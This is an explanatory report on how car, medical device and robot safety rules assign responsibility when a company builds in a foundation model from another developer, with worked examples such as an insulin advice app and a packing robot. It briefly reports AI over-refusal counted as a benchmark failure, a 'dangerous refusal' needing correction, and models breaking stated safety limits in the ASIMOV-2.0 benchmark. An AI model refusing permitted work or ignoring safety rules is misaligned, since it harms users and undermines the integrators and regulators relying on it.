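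**AI safety requirements.** The carmaker turns a safety goal for the vehicle into measurable requirements for the AI system. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses stop-sign recognition as an example. The carmaker first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. It then calculates the acceptable chance of missing any one sign, based on how many a car is likely to meet. The detection requirement also accounts for the many frames in which the camera sees each sign and the distance the car needs to brake comfortably. In Hawkins's example, the model must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and cap the error in the sign's position at 1.2 metres.

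*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already derived targets for the AI component from the vehicle's overall risk target. According to the paper, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The problem is worse for a driving model that goes straight from camera images to a planned path, because it may have no separate sign detector to which the carmaker could assign the 95%. The carmaker would have to test whether the car stops at the sign, and would learn less about why it sometimes does not.

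ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset almost as a product, with its own requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software vendor's summary, lists representativeness, completeness and traceability among the properties to consider. As in aviation, the integrator can do this work for its own test and fine-tuning data but depends on the model's developer for all other data.

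The **assurance argument** is the part of the safety case that deals with the AI system. It connects a claim, such as that the model detects stop signs well enough, to evidence, and it must also cover the limits of that evidence. Hawkins notes that the team must tell the designers of the surrounding system about any part of the input range where the model misses its requirements. The designers can then add a safeguard or restrict where the car may use the function. If the developer supplies no training record, the carmaker can substitute other evidence but must persuade an assessor that it is good enough.

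**Tool confidence.** A fault in the software used to train or convert a model could damage the model without anyone noticing. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore brings AI development frameworks under the older practice of checking tools according to the harm their errors could cause. The developer of a bought-in model ran most of these tools, so it would have to say which frameworks and versions it used and how it checked them. Ansys expects a later standard, ISO 22440, to expand the clause on tool confidence.

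The specification seems to contain little about pre-trained models. Its table of contents lists no main clause on pre-trained or supplier-provided models. The closest heading in ISO's August 2024 draft is transfer learning, which appears among training measures in an annex that only gives guidance. Feakins and colleagues see a related gap in how the specification covers value alignment, which here means that a system behaves in line with human values and the intentions behind it. The specification has a few short sections on it.

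Those sections suggest several methods, which differ in who can carry them out. A carmaker can run adversarial and robustness tests on a hosted model and write instructions for how it should behave. Reward modelling, which trains a model further on judgements of its answers, is expensive, and usually only the developer does it. A carmaker that finds a dangerous refusal may therefore have to ask the developer to correct it.

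A follow-on project, ISO TR 25016, could fill the gap. Work on it began on 2 June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards body. The entry does not mention suppliers or pre-trained models. A technical report can include worked examples but cannot set requirements, so a binding rule would have to come from elsewhere. The more obvious opportunity to fill the gap is the revision of ISO/PAS 8800 itself, which ISO lists as due.

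Companies are still learning to use the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports interviews with industry professionals and researchers. Some knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it. A model developer that asks a carmaker which ISO/PAS 8800 documents to supply may find that the carmaker has not decided.

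### A cabin assistant and a licensed driver

Foundation models have two quite different roles in cars, and the more common is the voice assistant. *DriveSafe* (2026) names Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Tesla among the carmakers that have introduced or are developing generative AI assistants, and reports that Renault has announced the use of OpenAI's models in its in-vehicle assistants.

The carmaker is responsible for the approval of the vehicle, including the assistant. If the carmaker ensures that no safety function depends on the assistant, the model developer has no safety responsibility under ISO 26262, and the two companies need no development interface agreement. The carmaker must still show that the assistant cannot interfere with the brakes, steering or warnings, but it can do this without knowing how the developer trained the model.

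This arrangement depends on keeping the assistant separate from anything that affects safety. That is easy if the assistant only changes the music. An assistant that explains a warning light could persuade a driver to keep going with failing brakes, even though it isn't connected to the brakes. If the carmaker later lets the assistant change the car's speed or lane, as Talk2Drive does, the model takes on a safety role, and its developer may never have agreed to provide evidence for that role.

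In the other role, the model drives the car. Nissan announced in April 2025 that the next generation of its ProPILOT driver-assistance system would use software from Wayve, a British company that trains driving models. It planned to launch the system in fiscal year 2027. In December 2025 the two companies signed agreements to use the technology across a wide range of Nissan vehicles.

Nissan will sell the cars, so it will seek type-approval or certify them. But Wayve's software contributes directly to steering and braking, so Wayve would not fit the exemption for suppliers without safety responsibility. Presumably the companies have a detailed development interface agreement, or Wayve's driving model was developed as a safety element out of context. Nissan's public announcements cover the system's abilities and launch plans, and carmakers normally keep such agreements confidential, so outsiders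 cannot tell whether Nissan can inspect Wayve's training data or which company has to investigate a near miss.

Wayve is nonetheless better placed than a chatbot developer to supply what these standards require. It trains its model for driving, so it and the carmaker can agree on roads, speeds and weather. The contract also matters enough to both companies to justify the work.

### Who answers to the state

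ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A development interface agreement does not change who answers to the authorities, which under European type-approval is the vehicle's manufacturer. UN rules, which the EU and many countries outside it apply, can impose requirements on suppliers through the manufacturer. For example, UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to make suitable arrangements with suppliers, such as contracts and clearly defined interfaces, so that their safety management also meets the regulation's requirements. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates.

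In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it forward for a vote planned for June. The draft relies on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system. A carmaker that licensed its driving model from a developer would have difficulty preparing the safety case, or preparing for the audit, without the developer's cooperation.

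In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, federal law treats a defect in a vehicle's original equipment, including parts bought from suppliers, as a defect in the vehicle. If a licensed driving model proved unsafe, the carmaker would have to run the recall, even if only the developer could retrain it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a different arrangement. Before the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself, a company must take on the role of authorised self-driving entity, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally when the self-driving feature is on. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and able to do the job. The government intends to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

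The Act does not require the authorised entity to be the carmaker, so it could be the developer of the driving model. The role does not apply to an assistance system that needs an attentive driver. But if Nissan later sold a self-driving car in Britain with Wayve as the authorised entity, Wayve would answer to the government for how the car drove, while Nissan remained responsible for the vehicle's type-approval. Nissan already needs evidence from Wayve about the model, and Wayve would then also need evidence from Nissan about the brakes, sensors and steering.

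## How medical device rules treat a model the manufacturer did not build

Medical device companies have bought software from outside suppliers for decades, mostly operating systems, databases and code libraries. The rules assign the compliance work to the manufacturer (device law's term for the integrator) and require less paperwork from the supplier than aviation rules do. A manufacturer can therefore meet much of what the rules require even if the model's developer tells it nothing, provided a wrong output could do little harm.

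That proviso matters for an app that advises people with diabetes on adjusting their long-acting insulin. Suppose the app sends each user's question and recent glucose readings to a hosted language model and displays the answer.

### Software of unknown provenance

Under IEC 62304, the software life-cycle standard, software is of unknown provenance if it is generally available and was not developed for use in a medical device. The label also covers earlier software that lacks adequate development records. A general-purpose language model meets the first criterion, so it qualifies even if its developer keeps excellent records.

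The manufacturer must record the item's title, supplier and exact version. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also specify what the item has to do, how well, and what hardware and software it needs. The maker of the insulin app might require the model to read a table of glucose values without error and to answer within five seconds.

The manufacturer then works out how an unexpected result from the item could contribute to harm. Glucose readings are given in two units that differ by a factor of about 18, so a model that confuses them could recommend a dangerous dose. Where such a hazard exists, the manufacturer must at least evaluate any list of known faults the supplier has published for that version. The manufacturer's maintenance plan must also cover upgrades, patches and the end of the supplier's support.

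The manufacturer can meet these requirements without the supplier's cooperation, which makes compliance easier but serves patients less well. If a developer publishes no fault list, the manufacturer has none to evaluate, so the standard requires less when the supplier is secretive. Fault lists are also more useful for conventional software than for language models. A database vendor can report that one version corrupts dates before 1970, and a customer can check whether its product uses such dates. But if a developer warns that its language model sometimes states falsehoods, the maker of the insulin app still can't tell which questions will produce them.

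### Purchasing controls

ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical device companies, requires the manufacturer to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and verify what they deliver, in proportion to the risk. Where applicable, the manufacturer must also obtain a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before making a change that affects the agreed requirements.

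On 2 February 2026 the FDA's new Quality Management System Regulation made ISO 13485 the core of the US rule. The older rule called for suppliers to agree "where possible" to give notice of changes. Inspectors can now read a manufacturer's reports on its supplier audits, which the older rule generally shielded from them. However, the regulation does not apply to companies that make only components of a device. The insulin app's manufacturer must control its supplier, but the model's developer has no duty to accept that control.

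If the developer refuses an audit, the manufacturer can rely more heavily on checking the model itself. A company that buys screws measures a sample from each delivery. A hosted model has no deliveries, so the nearest equivalent is to send it the same test questions at regular intervals. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the consultancy asked the FDA in October 2024 whether a nightly test would be enough to catch an unannounced change by a cloud supplier. Such a test finds a change only after it has happened, and only if it affects the answers to the test questions.

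### The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software

The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software is the only one of these documents that directly addresses a supplier that will not share its files. For any device, the agency recommends that the manufacturer identify the software and its version, explain why it is appropriate, test it, list its known problems and explain how the manufacturer will control which version is used.

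The FDA recommends more evidence when a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The manufacturer should show that the supplier's development methods were adequate for the intended use, preferably by auditing the supplier. It should also show how it would maintain the software if the supplier stopped supporting it. If an audit is impossible and the risk remains high after the manufacturer adds safeguards, the FDA warns that the software may not be appropriate for the device.

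The insulin app falls into this group because a large overdose can be fatal. Its manufacturer could add a conventional program that blocks any dose outside a range set by the patient's doctor. If that lowered the risk enough, the closed files would matter less. Without such a safeguard, the manufacturer would need an audit that a large model developer has little reason to grant to one small customer. The manufacturer would also struggle to show how it could maintain a hosted model after the developer switched the model off.

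| Rule | What the manufacturer does | If the supplier will not open its files |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Identifies the version, specifies what the software must do, analyses hazards, evaluates published fault lists | It can still comply, using its own analysis and tests |
| ISO 13485 and the US quality rule | Selects and monitors suppliers, verifies purchases, seeks notice of changes | It verifies more itself or chooses another supplier |
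| FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software | Justifies and tests the software; for high-risk devices, also shows that the supplier's methods were adequate | It reduces the risk by other means, or the software may be unsuitable |

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

These rules predate language models, and the FDA is considering what to add. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA says on the paper's web page that it is not setting out what evidence it expects in applications. It also leaves open whether it has the legal powers the ideas would require.

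Formal FDA policy could take years. The law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy one device at a time, and Covington thinks it could do so again.

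The FDA is considering a new approach because generative AI has too many possible inputs and outputs to list manageably. Software testers usually try a representative sample, but the agency says the range for these devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The FDA would place each function of a device on a risk grid with two axes. The activity axis has four steps: giving information without directing anyone, directing a person to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The consequences axis runs from limited to severe, based on the harm that could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

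Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice to makers of such devices, reports the paper's examples. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while software that tells a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin carries a lot, even though it only provides information. Likewise, among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

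The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. A specific, personal answer can direct a patient even if it avoids the word "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" does not change that. A conversation can start with general information and drift into instructions. The agency is considering whether to rate functions for patients as riskier, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. When software decides who needs urgent care, the agency counts unnecessary referrals as errors as well as missed emergencies, because sending everybody to hospital also does harm.

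The drift towards instructions is a particular problem with a bought-in model, because how readily the model gives specific advice depends partly on the developer's training. A new version that gives specific medical advice more readily could move the insulin app to a riskier part of the grid even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

The grid is not yet precise enough for a manufacturer to rely on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that they come with no clear criteria for placing a device. Two manufacturers could describe similar devices in slightly different words and face very different requirements. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to its three existing device classes or what evidence each part of the grid would require. The FDA also has not settled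 which generative AI functions count as devices.

Before a device goes on sale, the FDA would assess its competence, roughly as medical boards assess doctors. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgement on a selection of cases, then observe the doctor at work. A device's assessment would start with benchmarking, which means running the device on large sets of test cases outside patient care.

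Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover, depending on the device. Three concern safety, four clinical skill, two how well performance holds up in new circumstances, and one the ability of AI agents to carry out tasks with several steps. For the insulin app, the tests could include:

- whether it recognises dangerously low blood sugar and sends the patient for help in time;
- whether it keeps to its subject when a user tries to trick or pressure it;
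- whether it admits uncertainty when the evidence is disputed or out of date;
- whether it converts units and calculates doses correctly;
- whether it gives consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and serves speakers of different dialects equally well.

Refusing too often would also count as a failure, so a manufacturer would have to measure any over-caution in the model it bought.

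The manufacturer would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The people grading the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same principle to a language model used as a grader, so the manufacturer would probably need a grading model from a different developer than the one that made the device's model.

The FDA acknowledges that a model may have been trained on the questions in public benchmarks. A manufacturer that cannot check this with the developer is safer writing new test cases or using patient records that the developer cannot have had. The FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

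**Clinical confirmation.** Good benchmark results may not carry over to a busy clinic, so the FDA would add a check under realistic conditions. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on real patient data from the past.
2. In shadow deployment, the device processes live cases, but nobody sees its outputs or uses them in care.
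3. Trained actors play patients and interact with the device.
4. Clinicians judge the device's outputs in real cases.
5. The manufacturer runs a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single correct answer, the agency suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. It has not settled how many cases would be enough.

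Critics accept much of this testing but doubt the framework around it. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that manufacturers already do. Lenz's more serious objection is that pass marks should follow from design requirements, and the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Before the maker of the insulin app can require that fewer than one answer in 100,000 give an unsafe dose, it has to define an unsafe dose for patients who differ in diet, kidney function and other medicines. The Chamber dislikes the language of competence altogether and would prefer tests of specific tasks, because passing a broad exam could suggest a general ability that the device lacks.

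The FDA also asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring once patients use it. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this supervision, though Hall Render notes that somebody would have to evaluate those systems too.

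Innolitics strongly favours relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the model and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company with no revenue yet. Monitoring, it says, continues for as long as the device is in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. This argument has some force for a hosted model, because the developer may replace the version that the manufacturer studied.

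Reviewing a random sample of answers works much less well for rare, severe errors. Suppose the insulin app recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers and gives 100,000 answers a month. It would make about ten such errors a month, but clinicians reviewing 300 randomly chosen answers would have only about a 3% chance of seeing even one. Automatic checks on every answer would do better, and a manufacturer with reliable checks could use them to block the dangerous doses before patients see them.

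Lenz is sceptical for another reason. The FDA has suggested in earlier guidance that data collected after sale could make up for some uncertainty before sale, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. The quality rules also require a manufacturer to verify a device again after changing its design, but a generative AI device's performance may drift without a design change.

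The FDA also has not decided who would do the monitoring. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies, standards bodies and others.

Under the paper's approach, the FDA would evaluate the device as patients or clinicians will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A model's high score on a medical exam would not be enough for the FDA to clear the insulin app. The app's maker would have to test its own combination of model, instructions, safeguards and screen design, and another company using the same model would have to do the same for its own product.

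This principle helps a manufacturer whose supplier is secretive, because the manufacturer can test a finished device without seeing inside the model. But the trade publication MedTech Dive notes that the FDA, like the manufacturer, may struggle to learn how a third-party model works. The agency is considering confidential files, called foundation model device master files, that could supply some of that information. It also asks how manufacturers should detect and handle a developer's changes to the model, and whether change plans approved in advance could cover some of them.

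### Responses to the FDA

The FDA's docket had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*. Groups representing healthcare providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argued that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telemedicine group, also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

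These demands divide responsibility between doctors and industry more clearly than they divide it within industry. A "maker" can be the company that sells the insulin app or the one that trained the language model. If providers mean the company best equipped to evaluate the tool, which company that is depends on what needs evaluating. The app's manufacturer is better placed to test the finished product on patients with diabetes, while the model's developer is better placed to explain why the model suddenly confuses two units.

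The Chamber says its comment draws on feedback from both device manufacturers and foundation model providers. It therefore shows what the two groups can agree on, such as clearer criteria and tests of specific tasks, but not where they differ. They have reason to differ over disclosure, because manufacturers need information that providers may regard as trade secrets.

Stakeholders disagree about whether new rules are needed at all. In January 2025 AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI. The American College of Radiology replied that the agency needed to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

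### Aidoc's clearances and why they are a limited precedent

The FDA has already cleared devices that contain a foundation model. Aidoc makes software that flags urgent findings in medical scans, and the public FDA summaries for its January and February 2026 clearances name a foundation model called CARE. But Aidoc built CARE itself, so the company is both developer and integrator.

Because Aidoc trained the model itself, it can look up which scans it used and keep the test scans separate. It can also document the training under its own quality system, decide when to change the model, and retrain it if hospitals report a fault. A model developed for use in medical devices, with adequate records, is not software of unknown provenance.

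Aidoc's task is also easier to test. Triage software either flags a scan for a suspected condition or does not, so the company can compare its results with radiologists' readings and count missed findings and false alarms. The insulin app answers in free text, and one answer can be right about the dose but wrong about when to take it.

The clearances therefore show that a device containing a foundation model can reach the US market, but not how much evidence the FDA would want about a model licensed from another company. For language models, UpDoc's clinician-supervised device, cleared in December 2025, is a closer comparison because the manufacturer kept the language model's role narrow.

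### The European Medical Device Regulation

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets out in its labelling, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it, so a developer that offers a language model for any task normally stays outside the regulation. A company that builds the model into an insulin adviser and sells it for that purpose becomes a manufacturer and is responsible for the whole device.

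Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the lower of two middle classes. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The insulin app would be in class IIb or III. In all three classes, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, has to assess the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation before the product can carry a CE mark.

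The regulation requires the manufacturer's quality system to cover the selection and control of suppliers. Notified bodies can extend their unannounced audits to a supplier's premises where appropriate, so an auditor could in principle ask to visit the company that trained the model. A developer that sells access through standard online terms has probably not agreed to such visits, and the manufacturer would have to explain to the notified body how it controls a supplier that auditors cannot visit.

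The rules also require software to perform repeatably and reliably in line with its intended use. A language model can give two different answers to the same question. Pinning the version and reducing randomness help, but small changes in the question's wording can still alter the output. A manufacturer could argue that answers are repeatable if they lead to the same safe treatment, even when the sentences differ. That seems reasonable for a device that explains test results, but if the output is an insulin dose, the number itself has to stay the same.

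Products that use language models can be certified under the European system. Prof. Valmed, a German assistant that answers clinicians' questions from a curated collection of medical documents, received a CE mark as a class IIb device in 2025. Manufacturers' technical documentation is confidential, so outsiders cannot see what evidence about the underlying model the notified body accepted.

The critics' broader objection is that device regulation is wrong to start from a product's intended use. In both Europe and the United States, a manufacturer begins its risk management by stating what the device is for. It then lists the hazards of that use and of foreseeable misuse, estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm, and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. This method assumes that a stated use limits what the product can do.

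A general-purpose model weakens that assumption. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of a device meant only to summarise a conversation between a patient and a clinician, which inserts a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. As with the unused functions of the pilot assistant, nobody can list everything the model might insert, and the manufacturer has little basis for estimating how often each error will occur. Eglovitch reports that the FDA cites two recent studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device frameworks. The studies propose assessment modelled on medical training and licensing instead.

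The manufacturer can answer part of this objection because the intended use applies to the device, not the model. It can limit who uses the device, which questions reach the model and which outputs reach the screen. If the insulin app can display only a dose within the doctor's range or a message to call the clinic, its maker can list the possible outputs and study the harm each could do. The risk analysis is then much like that for ordinary software, although the app may still choose the wrong dose within the range.

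The objection holds for a device that gives free-text medical advice on any subject. Its manufacturer can state an intended use, but that use is so broad that the hazard analysis has to cover most of medicine. Assessing competence on a sample of cases is then more realistic than trying to list every hazard, but the manufacturer would still lack the developer's knowledge of how the model came to behave as it does.

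## How robot and machinery rules treat a bought-in model

After an industrial robot arm leaves its maker, someone has to give it a gripper, a task and a program, and most of the danger depends on those choices. Robot safety rules therefore divide responsibility among the company that makes the robot, the company that builds the working cell around it, and the factory that uses the cell. They have no separate role for a company that supplies only the model that controls how the robot moves.

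### Robot maker, cell builder and user

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 is for the robot maker. According to ANSI, the US standards body, it covers hazards the maker can reasonably foresee and leaves hazards specific to an application, such as welding, to Part 2. Part 2 is for the company that assembles the robot cell. That company must deal with the hazards it can foresee. ISO calls it the integrator, but this section calls it the "cell builder" because a different company may build in the foundation model.

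Each company has to pass information to the next. Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* gives the example of an arm mounted on a moving base, where the robot maker may now have to explain how the arm's speed limit works while the base is moving. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the user receives a handbook for the whole cell, covering its intended use and limits.

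The 2025 edition also applies the term "collaborative", meaning suitable for sharing a space with people, to a complete application rather than to a robot by itself. IDEC, an automation company, explains that only the complete application can be approved as collaborative. This includes the robot, its gripper, the workpieces and the task program, so the same arm may qualify when it hands over sponges but not when it hands over knives.

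Suppose a cell builder sets up an arm to pack boxes beside a worker and uses a vision-language-action model to control it. The model replaces most of the task program, so the cell builder's risk assessment has to cover it. If the robot maker ships the arm with the model inside, the maker also has to consider the model under Part 1, although the maker cannot foresee every task. Users can also change the application by giving the arm new instructions. For example, a worker might tell the arm to pass the box cutter, but the cell builder may have assessed only the handling of cardboard boxes. The cell builder can prevent this by limiting the arm to a fixed list of instructions.

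Neither part of ISO 10218 gives the model's developer any duties, so the robot maker and the cell builder must get whatever they need from the developer by contract.

### The safety manual under IEC 61508

Robot makers and cell builders buy many safety components, such as laser scanners that stop an arm when somebody comes near. They rely on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, from which the car standard ISO 26262 was adapted. Under IEC 61508, the supplier provides a safety manual with each such component, much as the supplier of a car part developed out of context does. The manual specifies the component's exact version, what it does, how it can fail, how it behaves when it fails, the conditions of use and what the buyer must add.

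The buyer uses these details in the design. Suppose a scanner's manual gives a response time of 0.08 seconds and states that the scanner signals a stop if it detects a fault in itself. The arm needs another 0.4 seconds to come to rest. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 77 centimetres in those 0.48 seconds, so the cell builder must make the scanner react while the person is still further away than that. The calculation depends on the supplier guaranteeing a maximum response time.

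A foundation model's developer could supply some of this but would struggle to describe how the model fails, because the model can produce a wrong movement that looks like any other and triggers no fault signal.

IEC 61508 also accepts existing software that its supplier did not develop to the standard. The buyer can show that the software is proven in use, or assess it after the fact. Proof in use requires a long operating record for one version in similar conditions, and robot models rarely stay on the market long enough to build that record. For example, Google retired Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 a month after releasing its successor. An assessment after the fact depends largely on design and test records, which a model's buyer usually lacks.

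### Sorting AI by what it does for safety

IEC 61508 gives little guidance on machine learning. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes how the two might be used together. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It refines these into usage levels, shown here with examples from the packing cell.

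| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions | A vision model stops the arm when it sees a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A model checks whether the scanner's readings look plausible |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety function | A model drafts code for the stop function |
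| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model moves the arm, and a conventional scanner stops it |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model writes the address labels |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find methods to demonstrate them. Class III technology has no known set of methods for demonstrating the properties it needs.

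The packing cell's model belongs at level C, provided that a conventional scanner and controller can stop the arm whatever the model commands. Level D would be too lenient. If the model often swings the arm towards the worker, the scanner has to intervene more often, and each intervention is another chance for it to fail. The model could also make the arm pick up something sharp, which a scanner that only measures distance would not detect.

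The model's class depends on how narrowly the cell builder uses it. It cannot be Class I, because nobody specified its behaviour in a form that a reviewer could trace. If it accepts any spoken instruction in any surroundings, it belongs in Class III. A version fine-tuned to pack six known products under fixed lighting might reach Class II, because the cell builder could define the conditions and test across them. Until somebody demonstrates that a bought-in model can reach Class II, it should not perform the safety function itself.

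TR 5469 cannot set requirements, but its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. The series has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and BSI, the British standards body, describes its scope as the same as the original report's. It was still unfinished in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April.

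### What comes with Gemini Robotics

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced three Google DeepMind robot models on 30 July. Gemini Robotics 2 and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 are vision-language-action models that move robots, and On-Device 2 runs on the robot's own computer. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans tasks and hands the movements to another model. Any integrator can currently use ER 2 as a hosted service, but only selected partners can get the other two.

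Google DeepMind has published a model card, a short public description of the model, for each of the last two: *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) and *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Together with Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, the cards cover part of what a safety manual would.

| A safety manual would state | What Google publishes |
|---|---|
| Conditions of use | On-Device 2: tested mainly on standing two-armed robots; mobile robots and whole-body control are out of scope |
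| Limits | On-Device 2: weak on tasks unlike its training data and on robots with many joints. ER 2: not for safety-critical work |
| Response time | ER 2: complex requests take longer; no maximum |
| Failure behaviour | ER 2: can give incorrect information, especially when a request is ambiguous; no defined safe state |
| What the buyer must add | On-Device 2: controllers for collision avoidance, balance and force, plus safety mechanisms specific to the hardware |

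The last row is the most useful to a cell builder because it matches level C in TR 5469. Google DeepMind advises buyers to put conventional safety mechanisms around the model, and does not offer the model itself as a safety mechanism. The On-Device 2 card also mentions tests of collision rates on particular robots but gives no results, so a cell builder has to measure collision rates itself.

Most of the published numbers are success rates, which Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected from Google DeepMind's charts. With a two-fingered gripper, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 74.2% of general pick-and-place attempts and 89.6% of precise insertions. With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and it sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts.

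On-Device 2 can learn to control a new robot from a few hours of examples. After this training, it scored 53.3% on one type of robot and 75.6% on another, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor.

These figures help a buyer decide whether the robot is worth having, but they are a poor measure of safety. A robot can pack every box correctly and still hit a worker with its elbow, and a failure such as an unsealed bag usually hurts nobody. The cell builder needs to know what happened in the failed attempts, because a success rate counts a harmless miss and a dropped glass bulb equally as failures.

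*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test in which the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada calls this ability a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. However, Google DeepMind's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes the same kind of feature in the earlier version 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A cell builder can use the feature to prevent needless emergency stops but still needs the scanner.

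*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how far such models are from being reliable enough for a safety function. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0 from US hospital injury reports and limits of the kind found in robot standards. In one part, the model receives an image and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and must point to objects it may handle. Across 164 such cases, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke the rule between 38.6% and 75% of the time. By comparison, even the lowest safety integrity level requires a rarely used safety function to work at least nine out of ten times it is needed.

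The leading models did much better at recognising hazards in written descriptions, where they averaged 92.3%. When they had to watch a video, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Smaller, faster models, which are the ones that fit on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones. All of these models date from 2025 and have successors, and Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 improved significantly on following safety instructions. The benchmark uses generated images and no physical robot. Its results are a reason for a cell builder to enforce weight limits in the arm's own controller, but they do not predict how often a particular cell will exceed those limits.

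### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. Under it, the manufacturer is the company that makes a machine, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use is also a manufacturer. A robot arm without a specific application normally counts as partly completed machinery, so its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of which requirements the arm meets.

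A model's developer is neither kind of manufacturer, because a model is not an assembly of moving parts. But if the developer separately sells software intended to perform a safety function, that software is a safety component under the regulation, and the developer has to assess it, declare that it conforms and affix the CE mark. Developers of general-purpose models can avoid these duties by not offering the models for safety functions, which is Google DeepMind's approach.

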